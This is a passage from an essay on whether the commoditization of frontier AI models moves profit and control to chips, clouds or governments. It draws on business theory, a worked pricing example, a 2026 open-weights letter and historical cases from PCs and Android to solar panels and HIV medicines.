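Suppose that on June 12, anyone could have downloaded a model as good as Fable 5. A company in Berlin that ran a copy on its own computers would have lost nothing important, because no order to Anthropic could have switched that copy off. According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers described Washington's power over access as a "kill switch". An equally good open model would have protected anyone with the means to run it from that power.

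Users already had some of this protection. They could still use Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, so they lost only what Fable did better, which may have been very little for a company that needed routine code reviewed. A gatekeeper can do less harm when the best available substitute is closer to the blocked model.

The government would have had less to gain from the order, because it could not have kept Chinese or Russian intelligence services from getting a capability they could download. It might still have acted, since by Anthropic's account Kimi K2.7 could already do what the Amazon researchers had reported. An open model equal to Mythos, without its restrictions on access, would have protected the company in Berlin, but it would also have given those services what Lutnick wanted to deny them.

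Commoditization might have weakened Anthropic's position. If customers could have switched to an equal model within hours, many might not have come back after three weeks, so the company would have had more reason to accept the government's terms quickly. Commoditization can protect users from the effects of a government order to a developer while making the developer easier to pressure.

Governments could also act against open models. A user without enough chips to run one would have to rent them, often from an American cloud company that Washington can give orders to. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the American and Chinese governments both signalled in July that they planned to rein in open-weight models. The Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and Beijing was apparently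 considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open weights. Such measures could block new releases but not recall existing copies.

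## Why profit and control move to the scarce layer

The company in Berlin that downloads an open model still needs chips to run it, and a chip supplier can charge a high price or refuse to sell. The third premise of the hopeful argument is that the power model developers lose does not reappear in a neighbouring layer such as chips. Several business scholars, most writing long before ChatGPT, gave reasons to expect it to reappear.

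### Who profits from something easy to copy

In 1973, the British company EMI launched the CAT scanner, which makes cross-sectional X-ray images of the body, in the United States. By the eighth year after the launch, EMI had left the business, although its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield had shared a Nobel Prize for the invention. Hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI could not offer. General Electric and Technicare could offer both and could copy the scanner's essential features. The economist David Teece uses the case to explain who makes money from an invention in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper.

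Who profits from an invention depends on how easily others can copy it and on what else a seller needs, such as factories, distributors and repair services. Teece calls these complementary assets. An inventor with a strong patent or a well-kept secret has time to build or buy them. When copying is easy, many companies can offer the invention, and they all need the same complementary assets. Whoever controls a scarce asset can then make those companies compete for it. If a few established companies had an airtight monopoly over such an asset, Teece writes, they could conceivably take all the profit.

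Models are fairly easy to copy in this sense, since competitors can distil them and some developers publish the weights. The rest of Teece's argument fits AI less well. He expected trouble mainly from assets tailored to one invention, because companies can usually add general-purpose equipment fairly easily. AI chips are general-purpose, since the same chip can run almost anyone's model, but nobody can add them quickly. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* points out that Nvidia and the hyperscalers have multi-year contracts with TSMC and memory makers, which newcomers could not match in a reasonable time. For AI, an asset's scarcity therefore matters more than whether it is tailored to a particular model.

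In a 2004 talk transcribed in Asymco's *Ten years ago* (2014), Harvard Business School professor Clayton Christensen described how profit moves once a product has improved beyond what most customers can use. These customers stop paying extra for a better version and start to care about getting exactly what they need, quickly. Manufacturers respond by assembling the product from standard parts. Soon anyone can assemble it, and no assembler's version stands out. How well the product works then depends on the parts that are still not good enough, so the companies that make those parts earn the money. Christensen, Raynor and Verlinden write in *Skate to Where the Money Will Be* that IBM controlled 95% of the profits in mainframe computers before Intel and Microsoft captured most of the industry's profits.

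Christensen said that commoditization in one layer starts a "reciprocal process of decommoditization" in the next. Every's *Finding Power* calls this idea both the law of conservation of attractive profits and the law of conservation of modularity. One layer has to adapt so that its neighbour can work as well as possible. Software companies could not change Microsoft's Windows, so they had to fit their programs to it. Google could change Linux, a free operating system, and fitted it to its search engine, where the money was. An application company can likewise retrain an open-weight model to suit its product. Krikorian's view that the harness is the new centre of power follows the same logic.

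### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a component that holds back the rest of a system. It forms when the component's performance, quality or availability falls behind that of its complements, the products people use with it (Hannah and Eisenhardt, 2016, *Value Creation and Capture in a World of Bottlenecks*, drawing on work by Michael Jacobides and colleagues). For example, a shortage of affordable loans initially held back home solar power in the United States. Carliss Baldwin writes in *Bottlenecks, modules and dynamic architectural capabilities* that a bottleneck begins as a technical problem. A company that solves the problem can then earn money from it for years if property rights and the industry's organisation let the company keep control of the solution.

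A layer can become a bottleneck because the layers around it improve. When models get better and cheaper, people use them more, and the supply of chips falls behind demand. Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing faster than the capacity to serve them.

Bottlenecks can be hard to recognise from market shares. *Kingpins, Bottlenecks, and Value Dynamics Along a Sector* (Jacobides and Tae, 2015) examines how the stock market value of the American computer industry was split between segments such as assemblers, software developers and chipmakers. Segments tended to have a larger share if they contained a "kingpin", a company that stood out from its competitors in market value and research spending. Concentrated sales did not reliably predict a larger share, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which measures that concentration, could miss a bottleneck. The study was exploratory, and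 it used market value to measure both the kingpins and the segments' success, which may account for some of the link between them.

### A pricing example

Suppose buyers want 100 − P units of an AI service when its total price is P. Each unit needs a model and compute. The compute costs 20 per unit to supply, and the model costs nothing more to use once someone has developed it.

At first, one company sells the model and another sells the compute. If the compute seller charges 46.67, a model seller that charges m will sell 53.33 − m units and earn m × (53.33 − m). Its profit is highest when m is half of 53.33, or 26.67. With the model at that price, the compute seller would sell nothing if it charged 73.33, and its cost is 20. Its profit is highest halfway between the two, at 46.67. Neither seller can earn more by changing only its own price.

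The total price is 73.33, which includes a margin of 26.67 for the model seller and 26.67 for the compute seller. Buyers take 26.67 units, so each seller earns 26.67 × 26.67, or about 711. Most units are worth more to buyers than they pay, and this gain, the buyers' surplus, is half of 26.67 × (100 − 73.33), or about 356.

Now suppose equally good models appear and competition drives the price of a model to zero. The compute seller earns (P − 20) × (100 − P), which is highest when P is 60. Buyers take 40 units, their surplus rises to 800, and the compute seller's profit rises to 1,600. If compute sellers also have to compete, the price falls to 20 and buyers get all the surplus.

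| | Total price | Units sold | Model profit | Compute profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seller in each layer | 73.33 | 26.67 | 711 | 711 | 356 |
| Models a commodity, one compute seller | 60 | 40 | 0 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Competition in both layers | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 3,200 |

When models become commodities, buyers gain 444 and the compute seller gains 889, twice as much. The seller raises its price from 46.67 to 60 without improving anything, because none of what buyers are willing to pay now goes toward the model. Competition in compute would give buyers another 2,400, far more than they gained from free models.

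Despite the name "conservation of attractive profits", total profit changes, rising from 1,422 to 1,600 and then falling to zero. The same arithmetic applies to models. If compute became a commodity while one company still controlled the only good model, the total price would again be 60, and the model seller would earn the 1,600.

### Making a neighbouring product cheap on purpose

The compute seller in the example could spend up to 889 on a model, give it away, and still profit. Joel Spolsky, a programmer who had worked at Microsoft, described this strategy in *Strategy Letter V* (2002): "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." Cheap flights to Miami raise demand for hotel rooms there, so a hotel owner should want airlines to compete. Spolsky used the idea to explain why large companies paid programmers to write free software. IBM, for example, was becoming a consulting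 business, and customers who spent less on software could spend more on consulting.

Large technology companies did something similar in AI before ChatGPT. *The evolutionary dynamics of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon, 2021) describes how Google and Facebook developed TensorFlow and PyTorch, open-source software for building AI models. Google offered TensorFlow free to academics, who helped to improve it, and sold an enhanced version to businesses. Large cloud providers also gained from any wider use of AI because it increased demand for their clouds. The consultancy BCG put that extra demand at $5.7 billion in 2020. In 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *A new AI bottleneck is starting to worry investors*, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to invest nearly $700 billion, most of it in AI infrastructure.

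China's price war of May 2024 is a more direct test. Within about two weeks, Alibaba cut its model prices by up to 97% and Baidu made its main models free. 心怡 (2026) explains in the Chinese news report *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* that the large companies could afford this because cheap models brought customers to their clouds, where they earned the money back by renting out computing power. Start-ups without a cloud could not afford such cuts. In January 2025, one of them, 01.AI, gave up pre-training very large models, and a team from it joined Alibaba's cloud business.

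Prices later rose again. A survey of 17 Chinese suppliers in August 2025 found that more than 70% were raising prices, and in February 2026 Zhipu raised its prices by 67% to 100% with its new model GLM-5. Better models may explain part of the increase, but some weaker competitors had also left the market. A company with a profitable related business can drive out competitors by making a product cheap, which leaves less competition to keep the price low.

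Companies do not always follow the strategy. Spolsky thought Sun Microsystems was undermining itself, because it sold computers while promoting free software and Java, a programming language that let the same software run on any manufacturer's computers. If both software and hardware became commodities, Sun would have nothing scarce left to sell.

### Where the theory stops

Profit moves to a neighbouring layer only if that layer is scarce, and high profits attract companies that try to make it less scarce. Hannah and Eisenhardt note that companies often enter a bottleneck that holds back their own products. Entry may take years when it requires building a chip factory, but the theory doesn't rule it out.

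The theory also does not identify the next bottleneck in advance, and opinions differ about where it will be. Leo Fan, the founder of Cysic, told TheStreet that the danger was "a compute layer only five balance sheets can afford to build". Wish Wu, the chief executive of Pharos, expected advantages in both models and infrastructure to fade, and companies that build AI into people's daily work to last longer. Christensen himself forecast in 2004 that mobile phones would become collections of standard parts and that the money would move elsewhere, but three years later Apple launched the iPhone, whose hardware and software it designed together, and earned large profits from it.

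Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong* that Christensen's theory suits business customers better than consumers. The theory assumes that buyers are rational and can measure every quality they care about, and that products made from standard parts become good enough in all those qualities. These assumptions roughly fit a bank choosing a model to sort invoices, but not someone who likes a particular chatbot's manner. A developer could therefore keep some market power over consumers after its model had become a commodity for businesses.

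Control can also move separately from profit. Silicon Continent observes that Nvidia and TSMC ration their products instead of raising prices until demand matches supply, apparently because they want the market to grow. In the pricing example, suppose models are free and the compute seller has 40 units but charges only 30 for each, a price at which buyers want 70 units. The low price cuts the seller's profit from 1,600 to 400, but it lets the seller decide which buyers get the 40 units.

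A supplier's control also depends on whether it sells chips or rents them out. A company that sells a chip has little say over it afterwards, whereas a cloud company that rents one out can end the service, and a government can order it to. Neither supplier automatically gains an exclusive capability, because its customers have the same models, but a supplier could still run far more copies of those models than anyone else.

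### Nadella's essay

On June 14, 2026, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, published an essay on X called "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable". Nadella compared the concentration of AI with the first wave of globalisation, when economic output grew but the industries that moved abroad did not come back. He feared that models would absorb what a company knows how to do and turn it into a standard service that its competitors could also buy. If all the value went to a few models, he wrote, "the political economy will simply not tolerate it".

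Nadella fears that the model will be scarce and everything built on it will be a commodity. He wants each company to build its knowledge into AI systems that improve with use, so that it can replace the underlying model without losing its advantage. The company's knowledge would then be the scarce asset, and the model would be a commodity.

This would suit Microsoft, which could rent out the computers and sell much of the software. According to the Miami Herald's article, the hyperscaler a start-up relies on can still control the start-up's prices, access to data and relationships with customers. Nadella's plan protects a company from its model developer, but not from its cloud provider unless the company can move its systems to another cloud.

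### The letter of July 2026

Microsoft was among the first to sign *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted on July 24. The signatories cite open-source software, which now supports most of the internet, and argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices for routine work. They also say customers can keep their own data, adapt a model and avoid dependence on one supplier. They accept that open weights carry risks but oppose a ban, partly because they think openness improves security.

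They ask the government to expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers, fund shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as a normal technique and want narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying. None of their requests would limit the market power of chip or cloud companies, and some of the public money for compute would probably go to those companies.

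By August, the list had about 270 signatories. They included Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which sell chips, and Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave, which rent out computing power. DoorDash, Uber, SAP and Zoom, which use models in their products and would pay less for them, also signed. Huang said openly that free AI was good for chips and data centres, according to 心怡. Other signatories, such as Mozilla and the research group EleutherAI, have much less to gain from sales of compute.

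These interests are a reason to check the letter's claims, but they do not make the claims false. In the pricing example, a compute seller campaigning for free models could truthfully tell buyers that they would benefit, since their surplus would more than double. But commercial interest often shows most clearly in what a campaigner omits, and this seller would have no reason to mention the 2,400 that buyers could gain from competition in compute.

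The signatories say that open weights create rivalry among suppliers of cloud services and chips as well as among model developers, which is partly right. Any company with suitable chips can offer an open model, so customers can move to a cheaper host, whereas a developer can restrict a closed model to certain clouds. The rivalry is much weaker further up the supply chain, because the competing hosts may all buy from Nvidia, and Nvidia and AMD both rely on TSMC. The letter's evidence is therefore stronger for its claim that open weights bring cheaper models and more choice than for its claim that they keep the gains of AI out of "a few hands". OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) similarly found falling prices and some competition in foundation models, but significant risks to competition in the AI supply chain as a whole.

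Signing does not necessarily go against the interests of the signatories that sell models. Google also rents out cloud computing and designs chips, and Meta earns its money from advertising, so both could make up losses on models elsewhere. Mistral and Reflection have built their businesses around open weights. Cohere and SpaceX, the parent of xAI, also signed.

OpenAI's signature is harder to explain, because its business depends on selling models that others cannot match. 心怡 reports that OpenAI was not among the original 25 signatories but signed within a day, after its absence drew attention. Days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly warned policymakers in Washington about Chinese open models. The letter opposes restrictions on open weights but does not commit signatories to publishing any, so OpenAI gave up little by signing. Meta, for example, signed in the same year that it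 kept Muse Spark closed.

Anthropic, which did not sign, also has a commercial interest. Its margins are so high that it has more to lose from interchangeable models than almost anyone. Amodei's warnings about misuse therefore need as much scrutiny as Huang's enthusiasm, though they could still be right.

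## Technologies whose commoditization moved power elsewhere

Companies have gained power before when a product related to their own became a commodity, as Nvidia and the large cloud companies would if frontier AI models did. Suppliers and platform owners gained power from personal computers, open-source software and the internet, and China gained a different kind from solar panels. These four cases can't establish how often this happens, since commoditization has dispersed power in other industries. They do show who gained power and how long it took a rival or a court to weaken the winner.

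### Personal computers

When IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system, the software that runs other programs, from Microsoft. Both suppliers could also sell to IBM's competitors. The main obstacle to copying the computer was IBM's BIOS, a small program that starts the machine and links the operating system to the hardware. The Computer History Museum's *Send in the Clones* describes how Eagle released a compatible computer less than a year after the launch. IBM sued Eagle for copying the BIOS, and under the settlement Eagle halted production and wrote its own BIOS. IBM tolerated other compatible machines, known as clones. Programmers concentrated on software for IBM-compatible computers, so buyers could choose any brand and run the same programs.

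In 1986, an IBM PC-XT cost about $4,000, according to IT Business. *Econometric Estimates of Prices Indexes for Personal Computers in the 1990s* (Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport, 1993) estimated that prices fell by about 30% a year between 1989 and 1992, after adjusting for improvements in the machines. At that rate, a $4,000 computer would cost about $1,400 three years later.

IBM lost its lead in PCs. It had almost 45% of the market in 1986, when Compaq, which made clones, had 16.5%. By 1995, IBM's share of American sales was 8.3%, behind Compaq, Packard Bell and Apple, according to Tech Insider's *Worldwide PC Market Grew 24 Percent in 1995*. IBM recovered a little, to 10.1% of worldwide sales in late 1996 according to Tech Monitor, and later sold its PC business to Lenovo.

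Sales appear to have become less concentrated, as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of sellers' market shares. In 1986, IBM and Compaq alone contributed more than 2,200 points. In the United States in 1995, the five largest sellers contributed about 495 points and all the smaller ones together could add at most 265, so the index was below 800. The comparison is rough because the 1986 shares may be for a different region.

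Buyers of operating systems had much less choice. A US court decision from April 2000, reproduced in Scoop's *Microsoft Court Ruling*, put Microsoft's share of operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs above 95% worldwide, which gives an index above 9,000. Software companies wrote programs for Windows because most customers had it, and customers chose Windows because it ran the most programs. The court called this the applications barrier to entry. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson had found in November 1999 that Microsoft could charge substantially more than a competitive price for a long time without losing too many customers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excerpts of Judge's Finding in Microsoft Antitrust Case*.

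Dedrick, Kraemer and Linden, in *Who profits from innovation in global value chains?*, broke down the revenue from a 2005 HP notebook computer. HP sold it to distributors for an estimated $1,189, and the parts and assembly cost $856. Software and processor chips made up 39% of that cost. The economists also compared the companies' operating margins, the share of sales left after paying for production, research, marketing and other overheads.

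| Company | Contribution to the notebook | Operating margin, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Operating system | 36.6% |
| Intel | Processor and related chips | 31.1% |
| Hynix | Graphics memory | 24.9% |
| HP | Brand and specifications | 4.0% |
| Fujitsu | Hard drive | 3.8% |
| Four Taiwanese manufacturers (average) | Assembly | 2.4% |

Dedrick and colleagues treated any margin above 25% as abnormally high for the electronics industry. These margins are company-wide, so they are only a guide to what each company earned on the notebook. In *Who profits from Innovation in Global Value Chains*, Dedrick and Kraemer (2012) put the combined gross margin of Microsoft and Intel at 18% of the wholesale price, or about $214 a computer. HP's gross margin was larger, at 28%, but the company had little left after overheads.

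A computer can't work without a hard drive either, yet Fujitsu earned no more than HP. Several companies made interchangeable drives, whereas Microsoft and Intel each owned a standard that other components had to fit. Even the maker of a specialised part may have little power over its customer. PortalPlayer supplied the main chip for Apple's iPod and got 93% of its sales from Apple's assemblers. Apple could replace such a supplier when it next revised the product, within about 18 months, and in 2006 it began designing iPods without PortalPlayer's chips.

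Users gained a great deal from the clones, even though they had to buy Windows. Manufacturers shipped almost 208 million Intel-based products in 2005, and quality had risen as prices fell. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999) make the best case that power dispersed too. They examined thirty years of the computer industry and concluded that it ended up with "far more technological competition". Different companies led in different components, so no single company set the direction of the whole machine the way IBM had with its larger computers. Bresnahan and Greenstein also described how a new kind of computer can displace a dominant system by first serving customers whom the established companies neglect, then improving and competing for everyone else.

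Smartphones later weakened the power that Microsoft and Intel held through the PC. *Degrees of Freedom, Dimensions of Power* (Benkler, 2016) reports that by the middle of 2014 people were going online more with smartphones than with desktops and laptops. Most of those phones used neither Windows nor an Intel processor. The courts had done less to weaken Microsoft. Judge Jackson ordered the company's break-up in 2000, but an appeals court threw out the order in 2001, and in 2005 Microsoft still had the highest margin in HP's supply chain.

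### Open-source software

Linux is an operating system whose code anyone may use, change and pass on. It displaced many versions of Unix, an older system that companies such as Sun Microsystems sold with their own computers. Customers could now run similar software on cheap machines from any manufacturer without paying for a licence. Sun, whose strategy Spolsky had thought self-defeating, lost much of its business, and Oracle bought it in 2010. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) calls Linux the gold standard for cloud computing and supercomputers.

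Cloud companies grew large on this free software. Amazon launched its cloud service, Elastic Compute Cloud, in 2006. The company could install Linux on any number of servers without paying for each copy, and customers could move their Linux programs onto Amazon's machines with few changes. Amazon, Microsoft and Google now hold most of the world's cloud market.

The cost of data centres probably contributed more to this concentration than Linux did. A company with a million servers can run each one more cheaply than a company with a thousand, whatever operating system they use. But free software did not prevent the concentration, because it removed one cost for every cloud company and small ones still could not afford the data centres.

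Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, worries more about what cloud companies can do to their users than about what they charge. In 2009, Amazon deleted George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindle e-readers because the company that had uploaded the books did not own the rights. The Kindle ran on Linux, but this did not protect its owners because Amazon controlled the service that delivered and stored their books. Concentrated data can also attract outsiders, such as the US National Security Agency, which broke into Google's and Yahoo's cloud storage and collected millions of records of emails and other communications.

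Linux dispersed power in other ways. No company can withdraw it or decide who may use it, and a start-up gets the same operating system as Amazon. Intel and AMD both write code to make Linux work well on their chips, and every other user gets those improvements for free. Anyone unhappy with the project's direction can copy the code and develop it separately. Linux also helped Microsoft and Google challenge Amazon in the cloud, because customers can move ordinary Linux programs between providers fairly easily. This competition weakened Amazon's early lead but left most of the market with these three companies.

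When the first phone running Android, Google's operating system, went on sale in 2008, Nokia led the smartphone market with its own system. Google published Android's code and let manufacturers use it for free. Dozens of companies could now make phones that ran the same apps, and buyers got cheap smartphones. Nokia fell behind and sold its phone business to Microsoft in 2014.

Android's code was open, but Google's app store, the Play Store, was not, and a phone without a well-stocked app store is hard to sell. *Google Android* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) describes the conditions Google attached to the Play Store. To get a licence for it, a manufacturer had to install Google's search engine and Chrome browser on its phones. To install the Play Store and the search engine, it also had to promise not to sell any device with a version of Android that Google had not approved.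 A manufacturer that sold even one model with an unapproved version therefore risked losing the Play Store on all its other phones. Google also gave some manufacturers and mobile networks a share of its advertising revenue if they agreed not to install a competing search engine on a specified range of devices.

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, found in July 2018 that these restrictions served to protect Google's dominance in search and the advertising revenue it brought in. Android complemented Google's search engine, and Google made it cheap so that more people would search with Google. RedMonk describes both open source and open weights as "a tactic, not a business model", and Android fits that description. The free code attracted manufacturers, and contracts covering other products kept them from using it against Google.

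The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion. In September 2022, the EU's General Court upheld most of the decision, annulled the part about sharing revenue and cut the fine to €4.125 billion. Google appealed again, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on July 2, 2026, almost eight years after the original decision. The court accepted that people tend to keep using whatever app is already on their phone, and that Google had not shown that users' preferences or the quality of its services were enough to explain this.

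After the 2022 ruling, Google said that Android had created "more choice for everyone, not less", according to BusinessLIVE's *European court fines Google over €4bn for using Android system* (2022). This is true of phones, and partly true of app stores. Benkler considers competition from Android the main limit on what Apple can do with its own store. Owners of Android phones can also change a setting to install apps from outside Google's store. Amazon went further and built tablets on Android's code, with its own app store instead of Google's. But few companies could afford to do that, and most people never change the setting. Benkler thought the great majority of Android apps came from Google's store or Amazon's, although reliable figures were scarce.

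The European rulings removed contractual obstacles for manufacturers that want to sell a fork of Android, but a fork still lacked the apps and users that the Play Store already had. A regulator may therefore have to act while the new bottleneck is still forming, when harm is harder to prove.

Google has a similar influence over web browsers. It develops Chromium, an open-source browser that Microsoft and Brave use as the basis for their own. Nobel and colleagues argue that this gives Google outsized control over how the web develops. If Google changes how Chromium handles web pages, the other companies have to accept the change or pay programmers to maintain a different version. A developer whose open-weight model became the usual starting point for other companies' products could gain the same kind of influence without charging for anything.

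### Internet protocols

The internet's basic protocols, TCP/IP, are rules that computers follow to exchange data, and they are open to everyone. They treat emails, films and phone calls alike and don't require senders to identify themselves. Benkler points out that this design left no place in the network where one company could shut out another.

Access to the network was also close to a commodity. In the 1990s, a company needed little more than a bank of modems and a telephone line to become an internet provider, and the law required telephone companies to carry the traffic. More than 5,000 providers competed for customers. Closed online services such as AOL, which had offered subscribers a selection of content, lost the ability to decide what people could find.

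In March 2000, two AOL employees released Gnutella, a program for sharing files directly between users' computers. AOL tried to withdraw it a day later because it feared copyright lawsuits. But the employees had published the code under a free licence, and AOL could not stop other programmers from continuing to develop it.

In February 2014, by contrast, Apple rejected a game that mocked North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. It had earlier rejected cartoons about President Obama and an app for reading diplomatic cables on WikiLeaks. The iPhone used the same open protocols as the computers that had spread Gnutella, but Apple controlled the device and the only ordinary way to install software on it, so the game's developer could not get it onto ordinary iPhones without Apple's approval. By 2014, apps accounted for 88% of internet use on handheld devices.

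Search engines and social networks became concentrated for a different reason. TCP/IP can deliver a web page, but it doesn't help anyone find it or record who knows whom. Companies supplied these functions and kept the resulting search indexes and records of users' connections to themselves. A person who leaves Facebook for a smaller network loses touch with friends who stay, even though both networks use the same protocols. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) adds that the large platforms campaigned for open access to broadband while they were growing, then closed their own systems once dominant.

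This gave the platforms a kind of influence that no internet provider had in the 1990s. In one experiment, researchers changed the number of cheerful and gloomy posts in people's Facebook feeds, and the mood of the users' own posts shifted slightly in the same direction. In another, people who saw that their friends had voted were slightly more likely to vote. Even effects this small could change many votes on a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

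Even internet access became concentrated again. Only fibre-optic lines could match the speed of cable, which copper telephone wires could not, and laying fibre to every home is so expensive that few companies will do it in the same street. In late 2013 and early 2014, Netflix's films slowed where they entered the networks of Comcast and Verizon, two large American providers. Independent studies attributed this to a dispute over payment. The internet's protocols were still open, but customers who wanted faster films often had no other provider.

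Governments benefited from these new points of control too. In 2014, protesters in Kyiv received text messages telling them they were on record as participants in a "mass disturbance". Mobile operators have to keep track of which phones are near each tower and who pays for them, so whoever controls the network can identify the people in a crowd.

Some power did disperse, and much of it stayed dispersed. Anyone can still publish a website or start an online business without a protocol owner's permission, and customers of different email services can write to one another. Benkler credits the internet's open design with rapid growth in new companies and individual expression. He also notes that it helped criminals and spammers, and he regards neither centralised nor decentralised power as good in itself. He wants a system in which people always have some way around whoever is in control.

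Rivals and courts have weakened the platforms only a little. Apple and Google limit each other's power over phones, but a developer that both reject has almost no other way to reach phone users. An American judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search. In 2025 he ordered it to share some data with competitors but refused to make it sell Chrome. Because a second broadband network is so expensive to build, Benkler expected regulation to limit broadband providers' power more than competition would. He favoured rules requiring providers to connect with other networks and to treat all content and applications alike.

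The internet's history suggests that open-weight models may not settle who has power over AI. Open protocols prevented anyone from owning the basic network, but they had no effect on who would own the services that people came to depend on. Those services took years to emerge, so an observer who judged the internet by its 5,000 providers and AOL's failure to stop Gnutella would have missed most of the concentration that followed.

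### Solar panels

Solar panels are much closer to a pure commodity like wheat than computers are. A buyer who wants a certain amount of power can compare panels from many manufacturers mainly on price. To make panels, factories purify silicon into polysilicon, cut it into thin wafers, turn the wafers into cells that produce electricity, and assemble the cells into panels, called modules.

Companies in Japan, Germany and the United States led the solar industry in the early 2000s, but lower-cost Chinese manufacturers overtook them. After China pledged in 2020 to limit its carbon emissions, local governments competed to attract more factories with cheap land, tax breaks and finance, according to CSIS's *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*. This created far more capacity than the world needed. Module prices halved in 2023 and fell by another 25% in 2024. Polysilicon fell from 230,000 yuan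 a tonne to 65,000 in 2023, and then by a further 40%.

These prices ruined the manufacturers' profits. The International Energy Agency's *Recent trends* reports that the ten largest solar companies lost $4.5 billion in 2024. The losses have continued. TCL Solar, a large Chinese manufacturer, expected to lose 3.6 to 3.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to TaiyangNews' *China Solar PV News Snippets*.

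Solar manufacturing nevertheless remained concentrated in China. In 2022, the IEA put China's share of every manufacturing stage above 80% (S&P Global, 2022). Its 2026 figures give China about 85% of capacity across the solar supply chain and 95% for wafers (pv magazine Australia, *China's clean tech manufacturing dominance a supply chain risk*, 2026). The IEA also modelled a halt in China's exports. Factories elsewhere could in theory have met most demand for finished modules outside China in 2024, but they would have needed China for most of their wafers.

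Unlike Microsoft, Chinese solar manufacturers have almost no market power, because they compete so fiercely. The power China gained comes from its government's authority over nearly all of them. In January 2026, the government announced that from April 1 it would stop refunding value-added tax on exported wafers, cells and modules, according to IEA-PVPS, the IEA's research programme on solar power. That decision removed a subsidy from most of the world's supply. A government could use the same authority to block exports to a country during a dispute, even if its companies would rather sell.

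Solar generation has spread much further than manufacturing. The world added 605 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, and solar output was more than double its 2022 level, supplying more than 8% of all electricity, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). China accounted for nearly 61% of the new capacity, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026), but poorer countries gained too. IEA-PVPS's *A Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2025* (2026) estimates that Pakistan has 52.2 gigawatts, more than Australia or Italy, although Pakistan's official figure is lower. Distributed solar, including panels on homes and businesses, reached 286 gigawatts in 2025.

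The spread of solar generation is the best case for dispersal, because a panel needs no further supplies from its maker. If China stopped exporting panels, a factory in Lahore with panels on its roof would still have electricity for decades. A country that relies on imported gas would be in trouble within weeks if its supplier stopped exporting. An open-weight model run on its user's own chips resembles a panel in this respect. But a panel keeps most of its value as newer ones appear, whereas a model that was at the frontier in July may be well behind by the following spring. A halt in new releases would therefore affect people who depend on a recent model much sooner than a halt in panel exports would affect people who already own panels.

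Rival countries have begun to weaken China's position. Higher American tariffs helped raise domestic production of solar modules as a share of demand by 40 percentage points between 2023 and 2025. They also made modules more expensive, although tax credits and changes in trade offset about half the increase. Under current policies, the IEA expects the United States to make nearly all its own modules by 2030, and India's share of world production to rise from 4% in 2024 to 10%. China would still supply more than 70% of the world's modules and more than 80% of its wafers and polysilicon, whose suppliers are proving harder to replace than module assemblers.

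## Technologies whose commoditization dispersed power, and what set them apart

Cheap solar panels spread the ability to generate electricity but left manufacturing in China. As HIV medicines, strong encryption and small drones also spread from a few holders to many, drug companies lost the power to set the price of older HIV medicines, governments lost control over encryption, and large armies lost their near-monopoly on precise air strikes. In each case, though, a few companies or governments kept control of something the new users still needed.

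### HIV medicines

In 2000, a year of HIV treatment cost $10,000 to $15,000, and very few people in Africa could get it. Only the companies that developed the drugs sold them. *Does the political will exist to bring quality-assured and affordable drugs* attributes these prices to patents, which keep competitors from copying a drug for at least 20 years. India's 1970 patent law did not cover medicines themselves, so Indian companies could legally copy drugs patented in other countries. From 2001, they made HIV drugs on a large scale, including pills that combined several drugs.

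The average price that developing countries paid for a year of adult HIV treatment fell from $464 in 2003 to under $137 in 2015, according to *Affordability of adult HIV/AIDS treatment in developing countries*. Generic copies rose from 71% of purchases to about 99%. The Global Fund (2023), which finances treatment in poorer countries, then used competitive tenders to bring the price of the standard three-drug pill below $45 a year. By October 2025, it was paying $2.87 for 30 tablets, or about $35 a year, according to the Clinton Health Access Initiative's *2025 HIV Market Report*. South Africa runs its own tenders and pays about $29 a year. These figures don't all cover the same drugs, but treatment now costs less than 1% of what it did in 2000.

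Drug companies had offered poor countries discounts, but generic competition cut prices more. *A win-win solution?* finds that the generic cost less than the original manufacturer's discounted version for 27 of 30 products. Prices also tended to fall further as more competitors entered.

More than 25 million adults in countries with access to generics were on treatment in 2024. Their governments no longer depend on the original patent holders for these drugs, but they depend on India. A few Indian companies supplied more than 94% of the generic treatments that developing countries bought between 2003 and 2015. According to *A lifeline to treatment*, 96 of 100 countries bought from Indian generic manufacturers in 2008, and only 29 bought from generic manufacturers elsewhere. India in turn imports bulk drug ingredients, about 70% of them from China. In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19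 pandemic, India restricted exports of 26 drug ingredients and the medicines made from them. Supply has begun to spread a little. In May 2025, the Global Fund bought African-made supplies of the three-drug pill for the first time, from a Kenyan company.

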